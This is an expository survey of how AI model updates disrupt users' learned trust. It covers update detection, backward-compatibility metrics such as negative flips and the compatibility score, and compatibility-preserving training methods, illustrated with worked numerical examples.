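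The time it takes to recover the loss also depends on how well the user's old rule worked. Suppose that the imaginary doctor, who reviewed all 700 younger patients to catch 50 errors, gains one unit for accepting a right answer and loses 20 for accepting a wrong one. With the old classifier, she gained 300 units per 1,000 patients. After the update, she loses 120 units per 1,000 patients if she keeps her old rule, but gains 700 once she learns to review the elderly patients instead. For every 1,000 patients she sees after the update while still using the old rule, she therefore needs about 1,050 under the new rule to make up for the loss. A doctor who had known exactly which patients the old version got wrong would need 14,000, because the update improves her results much less.

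Relearning doesn't always recover the loss, because a more accurate version may leave the user with fewer answers she can safely accept. Bansal considers a person who accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and otherwise does the task herself. Suppose both versions are always right when they are confident. The old version is confident about 70 of every 100 cases and gets 15 of the other 30 right, while the new one is confident about only 50 and gets 38 of the other 50 right. Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, but at CAJA's payoffs the user's earnings fall from 280 cents to 200. She has no outdated beliefs to correct, so experience won't help her. Bansal calculated such effects on real datasets by assuming how people would behave rather than observing them.

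Frequent updates leave users less time to recover. The CAJA player described earlier needed about 45 rounds to learn a two-condition rule. If the player in the example keeps her old beliefs for 45 rounds after the update and then knows the new boundary, she loses 135 cents in that time and breaks even 720 rounds after the update. If the next version comes out after 300 rounds, she is still 84 cents behind and would probably have done better to skip the first update. People who start using the AI after an update have nothing to relearn, so updates do less harm on average where many users are new.

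An experienced player may need more than 45 rounds, because she has more evidence to overcome. Suppose that she judges each kind of object by its record. After s right answers and f wrong ones, she puts the chance that the next is right at

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2),

a standard estimate for someone who started with no opinion. If she has seen Marvin get small red circles right five times, one wrong answer lowers her estimate from 86% to 75%, and she stops accepting. If she has seen 20 right answers, it takes five wrong ones to bring her estimate below CAJA's 80% threshold. Learning that an old weakness has gone takes far longer. After 20 wrong answers on blue squares, she needs 84 right ones before accepting pays by her estimate.

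Players who think in rules may adapt faster, since one error on an object they thought was safe refutes a rule without exceptions. But Biswas and colleagues found that people change their beliefs about an AI too little, and Kelly and colleagues found that they don't fully separate its strengths from its weaknesses. Such people would be slow to relearn, but they would also lose less, because their knowledge was less accurate to begin with.

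The player's caution would be reasonable if Marvin had stayed the same, because a few surprising results shouldn't outweigh a long record. After an update, much of that record comes from a version she no longer uses. If she knows that Marvin has changed, she can give the old results less weight and learn the new boundary almost as fast as a beginner.

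## What users notice and do when a model changes

A user can discount her old experience with an AI only if she knows the AI has changed. Developers don't always announce updates, and a model's behavior can change substantially under the same name, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out. So she may have to detect the change from the answers alone.

### Detecting a silent update

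Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people can do this with a tool for identifying people in portraits from the American Civil War. The user submits a portrait, a face recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides which, if any, show the same person. The researchers used two versions of a Microsoft model, from 2017 and 2021. On average across the 20 portraits in the experiment, the 2017 version found 54% of the correct matches and returned 378 faces per search, while the 2021 version found 76% and returned 20.

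In the online experiment, 252 people did eight searches each without knowing which version they were using. After every search but the first, they judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance.

Participants showed no sign of being able to tell whether the model had changed. They answered "different" 57% of the time when it had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, since participants were right 57% of the time in the first case and only 38% in the second. But participants were right more often in the first case because they tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed.

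Participants could see how many faces each of the two searches had returned, which was a good clue. If they had assumed that any search with more than 20 results came from the old version, they would have been right for 35 of the 40 combinations of portrait and version. They could then have correctly judged whether the version had changed between searches nearly 80% of the time. But the number of results did not significantly affect their answers. Neither did the waiting time, although the researchers added a 12-second delay to one version for some participants.

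Participants relied instead on how accurate each search had seemed, which depends on the portrait as well as the model. Each face that a participant judged to be another view of the same person raised her rating of the search's accuracy by about 24 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. Neither version found a match for four of the 20 portraits, so a participant who went from an easy portrait to one of these might well think that the model had become worse. Although participants couldn't say when the model had changed, they gave the new version a higher average rating over all the searches (34, compared with 18 for the old one).

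Software can detect some unannounced changes by comparing many outputs. *You've Changed* (2025) applies statistical tests to text from a language model and estimates the probability that the model is different. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to do this with few queries, to keep monitoring cheap. It lists new instructions from the provider and different hardware among the possible causes, so a user who gets an alarm learns that something has changed but not where the AI now errs.

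### Whether the better model helped

Mohanty and colleagues' participants recognized slightly more of the correct matches on their lists with the new version (62.6%) than with the old one (56.1%, p = 0.003). About 81% of their identifications were correct with either version, and they made false identifications at similar rates when a list contained no correct match. The researchers conclude that the more accurate model hardly improved team performance.

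That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the comparison leaves out correct matches that the model never returned. The old version's lists contained 54% of the correct matches, and people recognized about 56% of those, so they found roughly 30% of all correct matches. For the new version, the same calculation gives about 48%. These are estimates from averages, but they suggest that the better model helped considerably, mainly by including the right face on the list more often. Participants also spent 17 seconds less on each search.

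Believing that the model had changed barely affected what participants did. They made about as many comparisons as before and spent as long on them, though they scrolled through two more results on average (p = 0.048). Long-time users might react differently because they have habits to revise.

### Users who know that a model is new

Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten existing users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website behind the experiment. In April 2023, the site added the new version and a button for switching between it and the old one. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs of their choice with both versions and kept a diary. They knew which version was new, but nobody had told them how it differed.

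Seven of the ten users preferred the new version. For individual photographs, users chose the new version 54 times, the old one 27 times and both 19 times. Some liked browsing the old version's longer lists, while others gave up after the first 50 faces. In one case, the old version ranked a match second and the new one missed it. The user could still find it because the site kept both versions.

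The users had conflicting theories about how the versions differed. One thought the new version looked at hairstyles first, and another thought it focused on eyes and noses. A third suspected that it could read writing on the photographs. Some found the old version slower, although both took equally long to return results. People can evidently know that a model is new without knowing how it differs, even when they have used the old one for some time.

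The diaries recorded users' preferences, but not whether they identified more people correctly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) studied reactions to new chatbots on Reddit, which likewise show how people feel about a change more clearly than how it affects their decisions. Mohanty and colleagues mention a more serious case from September 2023, in which a Tesla with a new version of its self-driving software swerved toward a highway median at high speed. The driver intervened in time, and several others reported similar problems. The case shows that an update can surprise people, but not how often this happens or whether drivers supervise the car more closely afterwards.

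To measure that in medicine, driving or programming, researchers would need to record people's decisions before and after an upgrade, along with those of a comparison group that kept the old version. Without that group, a hospital couldn't separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of a change in its patients or staff. Researchers would also need to separately analyze the cases where the AI got worse, because a better average could hide new mistakes.

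### Feelings and decisions

It matters that such studies measure decisions, because people can change their opinion of an AI without changing how they use it. Wang and Yin (2023) showed this in *Watch Out for Updates* by changing an AI's explanations while keeping its recommendations the same for everyone.

Participants judged 15 cases with the AI's advice, learned that the AI was being updated, and then judged 15 more. Each recommendation came with the two features that had influenced it most. After the update, one group saw the explanations the old version would have given. A second group saw explanations that usually kept one of those two features, and a third saw explanations that usually kept neither. Participants never learned whether the AI's recommendations were right.

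In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. They noticed when the explanations changed, but this had no reliable effect on their trust in the AI, their satisfaction with it or how often they followed its advice.

In two more experiments, with 394 and 412 people, participants predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans, a task where they had their own ideas about what should matter. In one experiment, the old version relied on features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the applicant's home state. For the group whose explanations changed most, sensible features such as credit score replaced these, and satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the group whose explanations stayed the same. In the other experiment, irrelevant features replaced sensible ones, and satisfaction fell by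 0.39 standard deviations.

Stated trust moved in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.20, though the margins of error for all participants combined just include zero. The changes were larger and clearer, at about 0.52 in each direction, among participants who had correctly learned the old version's patterns. But how often people followed the AI's advice did not reliably change in either experiment.

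All three groups received identical recommendations. A developer who relied on a survey would conclude that one update had made people trust the AI more and another had made them trust it less, but the groups' decisions did not reliably differ. Similarly, the imaginary doctor might say she is wary of her new classifier and still accept its advice on every elderly patient.

Biswas and colleagues note that feedback may change what a person says she believes about the AI without changing her decisions. Such a person may need clearer guidance on how to act on what she already believes, rather than more evidence about the AI's accuracy.

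Changed explanations may sometimes affect behavior despite Wang and Yin's result. A person who follows 12 of 15 recommendations both before and after an update may be following them in different kinds of cases. A further analysis of the loan experiments, limited to participants who had learned the old patterns, found that they followed the advice more or less often depending on how well the new explanations matched their own knowledge. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of 4 cents for each correct decision, and Wang and Yin caution that experts who make life-or-death decisions may behave differently.

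### The assumption that updates are improvements

Wang and Yin also found a tendency among participants who had learned how the old version worked. In all three experiments, those who thought the explanations had changed more were more likely to think the AI had become more accurate, although they had no feedback to support this and everyone had received the same recommendations. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect a new version to be better because companies always advertise new products as better, so they take a large change as a sign of a large improvement.

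This evidence is weaker than it looks because both measures came from the same questionnaire. Participants rated how much they agreed that the new version used very different features and that it seemed more accurate. Someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would rate both highly.

Assuming that a new version is better is often reasonable as a first guess, since developers usually test a new version before they release it. People go wrong when they assume it is better on every kind of case. The imaginary doctor's new classifier, for example, is better overall but worse on elderly patients. Announcing a model as "new" could encourage the same mistake. Mohanty and colleagues propose testing this by giving people a worse model labeled "new" and seeing whether they prefer it.

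### Showing people what has changed

A developer could instead show users how the two versions behave on the same case. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested several ways of choosing that case. Participants trained a simulated agent that moves around a small board, collects colored balls for points and tries to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, they watched it play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then picked the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections and offered it as an update.

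The 280 people whose data the researchers analyzed belonged to four groups.

| Group | What participants saw after each update |
|---|---|
| Notice only | A message about the update, which took effect automatically |
| Same board | Both versions playing the board on which the participant had just made corrections |
| Random board | Both versions playing a board picked at random from a set of 18 |
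| Largest difference | Both versions playing a board where their scores differed most |

Participants in the last three groups could accept or reject each update, and the researchers warned them that some updates would make the agent worse. A choice counted as correct if the chosen version scored higher on average across the 18 boards.

People who saw the largest difference chose correctly most often. When an update made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board. The same-board group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on that particular board. For updates that helped, they judged this correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the largest-difference group.

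The size of the test statistics implies that the researchers counted each choice as a separate observation, although each person made several. Counting them this way makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are, but a gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Solomon and colleagues interpret the low figure of 42.0% as a sign that people assume updates help, but the demonstrations may also explain it. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where the participant had made corrections, but only 65% improved it across all 18. At least a quarter of the updates that didn't help overall must have looked like improvements on that board. If the same was true in the same-board group, many people who accepted a harmful update had seen the agent do better with it. The notice-only group can't settle the question because its members had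 no choice. A direct test would give people only the notice and let them reject the update.

Participants' opinions again differed from their results. The largest-difference demonstrations helped users reject bad updates, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, and the same-board group gave higher ratings for seeing how its feedback had changed the agent. A developer who chose between the methods by asking users would have had no reason to pick largest-difference.

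Showing only the largest difference can also mislead. If a new version scores ten points lower on one board and one point higher on each of the other 17, it is better overall, but the demonstration would show only the loss. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of demonstration, so that users see how the agent has changed on a familiar board and what else has changed. To do this, a developer must know where the versions differ and have a score that reflects what users want, which is easier on a small board than in a hospital.

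### When a notice is enough

Mohanty and colleagues' online experiment gave no participants a notice, while Wang and Yin, and Solomon and colleagues, both told all participants about the updates. So none of these studies measured the effect of a notice by itself, but CAJA's payoffs show how large that effect could be. In the earlier example, Marvin makes errors on blue squares until an update moves its errors to small red circles and raises its accuracy from 80% to 85%.

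| What the player learns about the update | Her best response | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep the old rule | 20 cents |
| Marvin has changed and is now 85% accurate | Accept every answer | 100 cents |
| Marvin now errs on small red circles and nothing else | Compute small red circles | 340 cents |

The notice is worth 80 cents here, but only if the player abandons a rule that used to work perfectly. Telling her where the new errors are adds another 240 cents. A vague notice can also reduce her earnings. Suppose that after the update Marvin errs only on small blue squares, which her old rule already covers. She earns 320 cents if she ignores the notice, but only 100 if it leads her to abandon the rule and accept everything. After such an update, the most useful notice would tell her that she can safely keep using her old rule.

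A notice is more useful where people quickly find out that an answer was wrong. A player who has seen Marvin get 20 small red circles right may need five wrong answers before she stops trusting him on them. If a notice leads her to give those 20 cases the weight of only five, she stops after one wrong answer and saves 64 cents. A programmer who runs every piece of code an AI writes also finds out quickly, as long as her tests expose the errors. She can work out the new error boundary herself if she knows to look for it.

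A notice that a model has changed does little to help users adjust if they learn the outcomes of their decisions late or never. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people who can't see how a system has changed may adapt more slowly and make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends this argument to changes outside the model, such as a redesigned interface or different oversight procedures, which can also make users' beliefs about the system outdated.

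Letting users discover the new errors for themselves may also do lasting harm. In an experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants saw a series of answers in which the AI's confidence was misleading. After the series ended, they continued to bet less on the AI and were worse at judging when it was right. So withdrawing a bad update may not restore the way people worked before it.

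When an update adds errors on cases where users have learned to trust the model, and they have no quick way to discover those errors, they need to see what changed. The imaginary doctor, for example, would need to know that all the remaining errors are on elderly patients, and ideally to see a few cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A message saying only that her classifier is now 98% accurate would be true, but it would give her no reason to review those patients.

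## Measuring how many old successes an update breaks

To tell users where a new version is worse, a developer has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Here is a made-up example of a program that sends each of ten letters to one of three departments.

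| Letter | Right department | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | billing | billing | billing | both right |
| 7 | sales | sales | support | negative flip |
| 8 and 9 | support | billing | support | positive flips |
| 10 | sales | billing | support | both wrong |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The compatibility score C is 6/7, or 0.86, because the new version keeps six of the old version's seven right answers. The negative flip rate is 10%. Prediction churn, the share of cases on which the two versions give different answers, is 40%. This includes letter 10, where one wrong answer replaced another. If a task has only two possible answers, churn is the sum of the negative and positive flip rates.

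With a₁ for the old accuracy and a₂ for the new, two equations connect these measures:

negative flip rate = a₁(1 − C)

a₂ − a₁ = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

The gain in accuracy therefore determines only the difference between the two kinds of flip. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. For every 100 cases, the new version may have fixed five errors and added none, which gives C = 1, or it may have fixed all 20 old errors and added 15, which gives C = 65/80 = 0.8125. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, C should be about 0.85, the new version's accuracy.

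Some researchers divide negative flips by the old version's successes instead of by all cases, and also call the result a negative flip rate. By that definition, the letters have a rate of 14%, which is 1 − C. The two rates can differ greatly when the old version was often wrong.

### The measurements of 2019

Bansal and colleagues measured C by training one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000. They did this for three tasks with two kinds of classifier and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case, such as a patient who will die, higher than a random negative one.

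| Task | Classifier | Old AUC | New AUC | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower default? | logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| | neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

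Performance rose in every row, yet the new classifiers got between 24% and 60% of the old successes wrong.

The lowest score needs a closer look. At best, a new version keeps a share C of the old successes and fixes every old error, so

a₂ ≤ C·a₁ + (1 − a₁).

With C = 0.40, the update can raise accuracy only if a₁ was below 62.5%. Most hospital patients survive, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would probably be more accurate than that. So either the old classifier was very poor, or the new one was less accurate despite its higher AUC.

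The second is possible because AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, while C depends on the threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no answers. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die. The old version predicts survival for everyone and is correct for 90. The new version ranks the patients perfectly, but its threshold is too low, so it predicts death for the 10 who die and for 54 who survive. Its AUC is 1, its accuracy is 46%, and C is 36/90, or 0.40. Raising the threshold would correct most of these errors without retraining.

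The table is good evidence that adding data doesn't by itself preserve old successes. It is weaker evidence about the updates people encounter at work, because few developers would release a classifier trained on 200 examples, and the table doesn't give the accuracies users would have experienced.

### Retraining, noise and hidden groups

Retraining can break old successes by chance alone. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of credit-risk classifiers on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.5% for both members of a pair, and C was 0.945, so retraining broke about one old success in 18 with no gain in average accuracy. Over 25 pairs, about 40% of the test cases flipped from right to wrong at least once. Many of these,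 but not all, were cases on which the classifiers had little confidence.

The researchers also introduced a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version made too. They wanted it because C can look excellent when a new version is nearly perfect. If Marvin's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% and his one remaining error is new, C is 0.99 but the second score is 0. The score uses the same negative flips with a different denominator:

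share of errors that are old = 1 − a₁(1 − C)/(1 − a₂)

This equation can reveal mistakes in published figures. For the credit-risk classifiers, it gives about 87%, but the paper reports 78.3%, so at least one of the averages must be wrong. If the second score is correct, retraining broke about 9% of old successes instead of 5.5%.

Srivastava and colleagues then simulated a common update, in which a developer adds a large, cheap dataset to a small, clean one. They added errors to part of the new data, for instance by swapping the labels of some cars and trucks, covering part of an image, or labeling trucks as cats. With 30% of the chosen labels swapped, the new image classifiers were more accurate overall and on both affected categories, but noticeably more of their errors were new.

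Checking accuracy by category can miss such damage. In one experiment, a language model judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and the researchers corrupted the labels of reviews that mentioned comedy. At some noise levels, accuracy improved on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At the highest of these levels, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% without noise. A developer could discover the problem by reading the flips, without having thought to check comedies.

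Flips can also break software that depends on the AI. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a program that reads characters on receipts and checks them against a list of fake company names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. An update with noisy labels raised overall accuracy from 64% to 77%, with C at 0.89, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had added no noise to that letter. They estimated that the chance of misreading "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%, so the fraud check would almost never catch that name.

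Adding categories can cause flips even if the new data is clean. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new categories reduce the margins between existing ones, so a slight boundary shift can turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

C does not distinguish between the kinds of success an update breaks, so later researchers have refined it. Sakai proposed a generalized metric in 2022, and *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) describes generalized metrics that account for true positives and false negatives. A true positive would be a patient the classifier correctly predicts will return to hospital, and a false negative would be a returning patient it fails to flag. An update that breaks ten correct warnings may do more harm than one that causes ten false alarms, but C is the same for both. The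 2026 paper also describes a measure of how much an update changes the AI's explanations. Wang and Yin's experiments suggest that such changes affect users' opinions more reliably than their decisions.

### Language models and their prompts

In an early and much-discussed measurement for language models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, according to Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026). Critics objected that this showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model that calls every number composite scores 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime, even if it could identify the primes when asked differently.

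The objection matters more to a developer, who may be able to recover the old results by rewriting the prompt, than to a user who keeps asking the same question and now gets wrong answers. Ma, Yang and Kästner studied how a model update can make a prompt that used to work perform worse at detecting toxic comments.

More recent models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query, replacing each model with a newer one but keeping the prompt. With one widely used prompt, switching from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 improved the results overall but lost 5.7% of the old model's correct judgments. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0%. A different prompt led to much higher losses for nearly all the model families, so C depends on both the model and the prompt,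 and a company can't assume that a score published for someone else's prompt applies to its own.

C also depends on the direction of the change. In the same study, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgments, while going back lost 21.8% of Llama 3.1's. The judgments that both models get right are the same in either direction, but Llama 3.1 got more right overall, so replacing it loses a larger share. A company that has already upgraded would therefore cause new negative flips by returning to the old model.

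*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares five pairs of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. The table shows some of its results, with losses as a share of old successes.

| Update | Task | Change in accuracy | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | school math | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | school math | +35.6 points | 4.9% |
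| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | exam questions | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | exam questions | −0.6 points | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | harder math | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

The same Qwen update broke hardly any old successes in school math but more than a quarter on the exam questions, so a single score for the whole model would leave out most of what a user needs to know. Mistral's high loss rate matters less than it seems to, because the old model had solved only 449 of up to 5,000 problems and few people would have relied on it for them. The new model failed on 248 of those 449, or roughly 5% of all the problems.

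On the exam questions, a user would be fairly safe from flips on answers the old model gave with high confidence. A question that flipped had a 74% to 84% chance of having had lower confidence than one that didn't. On one set of programming tasks, that figure was 44% to 64%, not much better than chance, although each update caused only 10 to 17 flips there.

Some newer versions are worse at a task. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 on its science questions. Average accuracy is enough to show a drop like that, so flip counts are most useful when accuracy has risen or stayed the same.

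### Separating real flips from chance

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, comparing two of its runs will show a negative flip on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of questions. Its C is 0.90 although nothing has changed. A model that is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy but a C of 1. Before blaming an update for its flips, a developer should therefore run the old version twice and count the flips between those runs.

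Cacioli looked for lasting changes using a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. He asked each model 2,000 exam questions ten times and recorded the share of right answers to each question. He divided the change in that share by its standard error, an estimate of how much it would vary by chance, and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

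For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, he compared this method with the usual practice of asking each question once and taking the model's most likely words. Asking once showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of those changes were not reliable. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Many of the missed questions matter to users. For example, a model that used to answer a question correctly every time and now does so six times in ten may still pass a single test.

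Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, for an overall gain of 2.8 points. Cacioli reports that 254 losses are within the range chance could produce, which extended up to 299. If a coin decided the direction of each of the 560 changes, about 280 would be losses, and more than 299 would be losses only about once in 20 tries. The test therefore seems to check whether losses are unusually common among the changes, not whether the answers changed at all, so the losses could still be real. The median change was nine answers in ten, which is far too large to be noise.

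*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares more recent models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions about science, mathematics and following instructions, and asks each model every question 50 times. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on that question is 9.5 percentage points with ten answers and 4.2 with 50. The paper compares the changes between versions with a permutation baseline. One way to build such a baseline is to shuffle the answers to a question between the two versions many times and see how large a difference appears by chance.

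Lucky guesses cause a different problem, because repeating the question doesn't remove a model's accidental preference for the right option. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. The expected share of negative flips due to luck is then

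(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂).

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction attributes right-to-wrong flips on 2% of questions to luck. If 10% of answers flipped from right to wrong, 8% remain after the correction. The paper's example gives about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula. In Sheng and Lu's study, negative flips were 12.2% of all the exam questions Qwen answered. With ten options per question, the correction leaves about 8.5%, so guessing explains a minority of the flips. But real models don't guess evenly, and two versions of one model may share the same guessing habits, which would make the correction too large.

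Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after a stage of training. They found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, with less in larger models. After training to follow instructions, forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, even as math improved. They argue that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another, since the average doesn't help a user who needs the forgotten fact.

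### Scoring free text

A summary or an email has no single right answer, so a developer first has to decide what counts as a flip. *MUSCLE* (2024) scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary. It found many negative flips, partly because small changes in wording can lower such a score. If any drop in score counts as a flip, an update breaks an old success when it changes "start", the word in the reference, to "begin".

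A developer can instead set a pass mark in advance, or count only score drops larger than those between two summaries by the old version. Where possible, it is better to test whether the text serves its purpose. Sheng and Lu ran tests on each model's programs and compared only the final answers to math problems, so changes in wording did not affect the results.

Even then, a change of format can look like a loss of ability. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to extract. A person could still read the answer but another program might not be able to, so whether this is a real flip depends on who or what uses the answer.

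### Flips that matter to users

None of these measures accounts for which answers users had learned to trust. The imaginary doctor's new classifier lost only 20 of the old one's 950 successes, all on elderly patients, so C is 930/950, or about 0.98. That is higher than almost every score reported above, but she accepted all 20 wrong answers. If the 20 new errors had been on younger patients, whose results she reviews anyway, C would have been the same and the update would have done no harm.

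A more relevant score would count only the cases where the old version was right and the doctor accepted its advice, which here are the 300 elderly patients. The harmful update keeps 280 of these successes, for a score of 0.93, and the harmless one keeps all 300. To compute this score, a developer needs records of which recommendations people accepted, but those records don't always show which ones people trusted. A doctor who accepts a prediction after checking it carefully leaves the same record as one who accepts it without checking.

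The test cases matter too. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a benchmark may contain cases that users rarely meet, and that a developer may reasonably give up some compatibility for accuracy if the broken cases are rare and the stakes are low. But a few broken cases in a test can also represent a request that thousands of people make every day.

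## Training updates that keep the old model's successes

If an update fails on too many cases that the old model got right, a developer can retrain it with a penalty for those errors. Bansal and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2019 and called it dissonance.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its total loss as small as possible. For a task with two answers, coded 0 and 1, the usual loss on one case is

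L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the right answer and p is the probability that the new model gives to answer 1. (The paper prints this formula without its minus sign, but minimizing that version would reward wrong answers.) Dissonance is the same loss, counted only where the old version was right:

D = L if the old version was right, and 0 if it was wrong.

Training then minimizes

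Lc = L + λ·D,

where the developer chooses λ. A case that the old version got right contributes (1 + λ)L, and any other case contributes L. If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, L is −log 0.6, or 0.51. With λ = 2, the case adds 1.53 to the total if the old version was right and 0.51 if it was wrong.

Dissonance penalizes the new model for giving the right answer any probability below 100% on cases the old model got right, not only for negative flips. For example, a new model that assigns the right answer a probability of 60% is penalized even though it answers correctly. Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, and a count of flips doesn't. Dissonance has no effect if the old model was right on every training case, because every case then has the weight 1 + λ and minimizing Lc gives the same model as minimizing L.

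### The price of an old success

Compatibility can reduce accuracy, as a small example shows. The new readmission classifier receives identical data for ten patients, so it must give all ten the same probability of returning to hospital. Four of them will return. The old version predicted a return for all ten and was right about those four. Ordinary training sets the probability at 40%, so the new version predicts "no return" for all ten, which fixes six errors and breaks four successes. With λ = 1, the four old successes count double, and the probability becomes 8/14, or 57%. The new version then predicts a return for all ten, as the old one did, which keeps the four successes but also the six errors.

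The 57% is also too high, since only 40% of such patients return. The classifier's confidence scores would mislead a doctor who reads them, so a developer who trains with dissonance should recalibrate the scores afterwards or not show them.

If the old answer is right for a share q of a group like this, training keeps the old answer when λ is above (1 − 2q)/q. This ratio is also the number of additional errors the team accepts for each old success it keeps.

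| Old answer right, of 100 | Fixes given up | Extra errors per success kept |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 3 |
| 5 | 95 | 18 |

A developer who sets λ to 3 will accept up to three extra errors to keep one old success. Keeping the first few successes adds few errors because the old answers were nearly as good as the new ones, but keeping the last few adds many because the model has to repeat answers that are nearly always wrong.

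Bansal and colleagues measured this kind of tradeoff on their recidivism, credit and mortality data by varying λ, again using old classifiers trained on only 200 examples. Over roughly the first half of the range, compatibility rose with little loss of performance, but after that performance fell more steeply. They conclude that a developer can choose a somewhat more compatible update without a significant loss of performance, which seems right for these data. Using an old classifier trained on so few examples probably exaggerates the performance loss at the far end of the range, because many of that classifier's successes were lucky.

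How large λ should be depends on the users. Let a be the share of the old version's right answers that they accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept. As long as they keep their old habits, a new error hurts them in proportion to a and a fix helps in proportion to b, so the best value is

λ = a/b − 1.

The best value of λ is zero for users who accept every answer, and the developer should then maximize accuracy alone. It is 1 for users who accept all the right answers and half of the wrong ones. For a user who knew the old error boundary exactly, no value is too high until she starts to learn the new one. The longer a version will stay in use, the lower λ should be, because users will have time to learn the new boundary and benefit from the fixes.

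### Copying the old model

Bansal and colleagues also tried two penalties that compare the new model with the old one instead of with the right answer. Imitation dissonance penalizes any difference between the two models' probabilities, while strict imitation penalizes differences only where the old model was right. Both resemble distillation, a technique for training one model to copy another's outputs, and both did worse than ordinary dissonance on all three datasets.

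With plain imitation, the new model learns the old one's mistakes. Strict imitation avoids that but still copies the old model's confidence. If the old model correctly predicted that a patient would return, with a probability of 60%, strict imitation pulls the new model toward 60%. The penalty is 0.67 if the new model gives 60% and 0.98 if it gives 90%, so the new model is penalized more for being more confident in a correct answer. This penalty makes sense when the old model is accurate and well calibrated, but a classifier trained on 200 examples is probably neither.

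Later work on images nearly reversed this ranking. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used that name for any training that reduces errors and negative flips together. Their simplest method was dissonance with λ = 1. Their main proposal, focal distillation, copies the old model on every case but with more weight on its successes. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

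(α + β·[old version right]) × distance between the two models' outputs.

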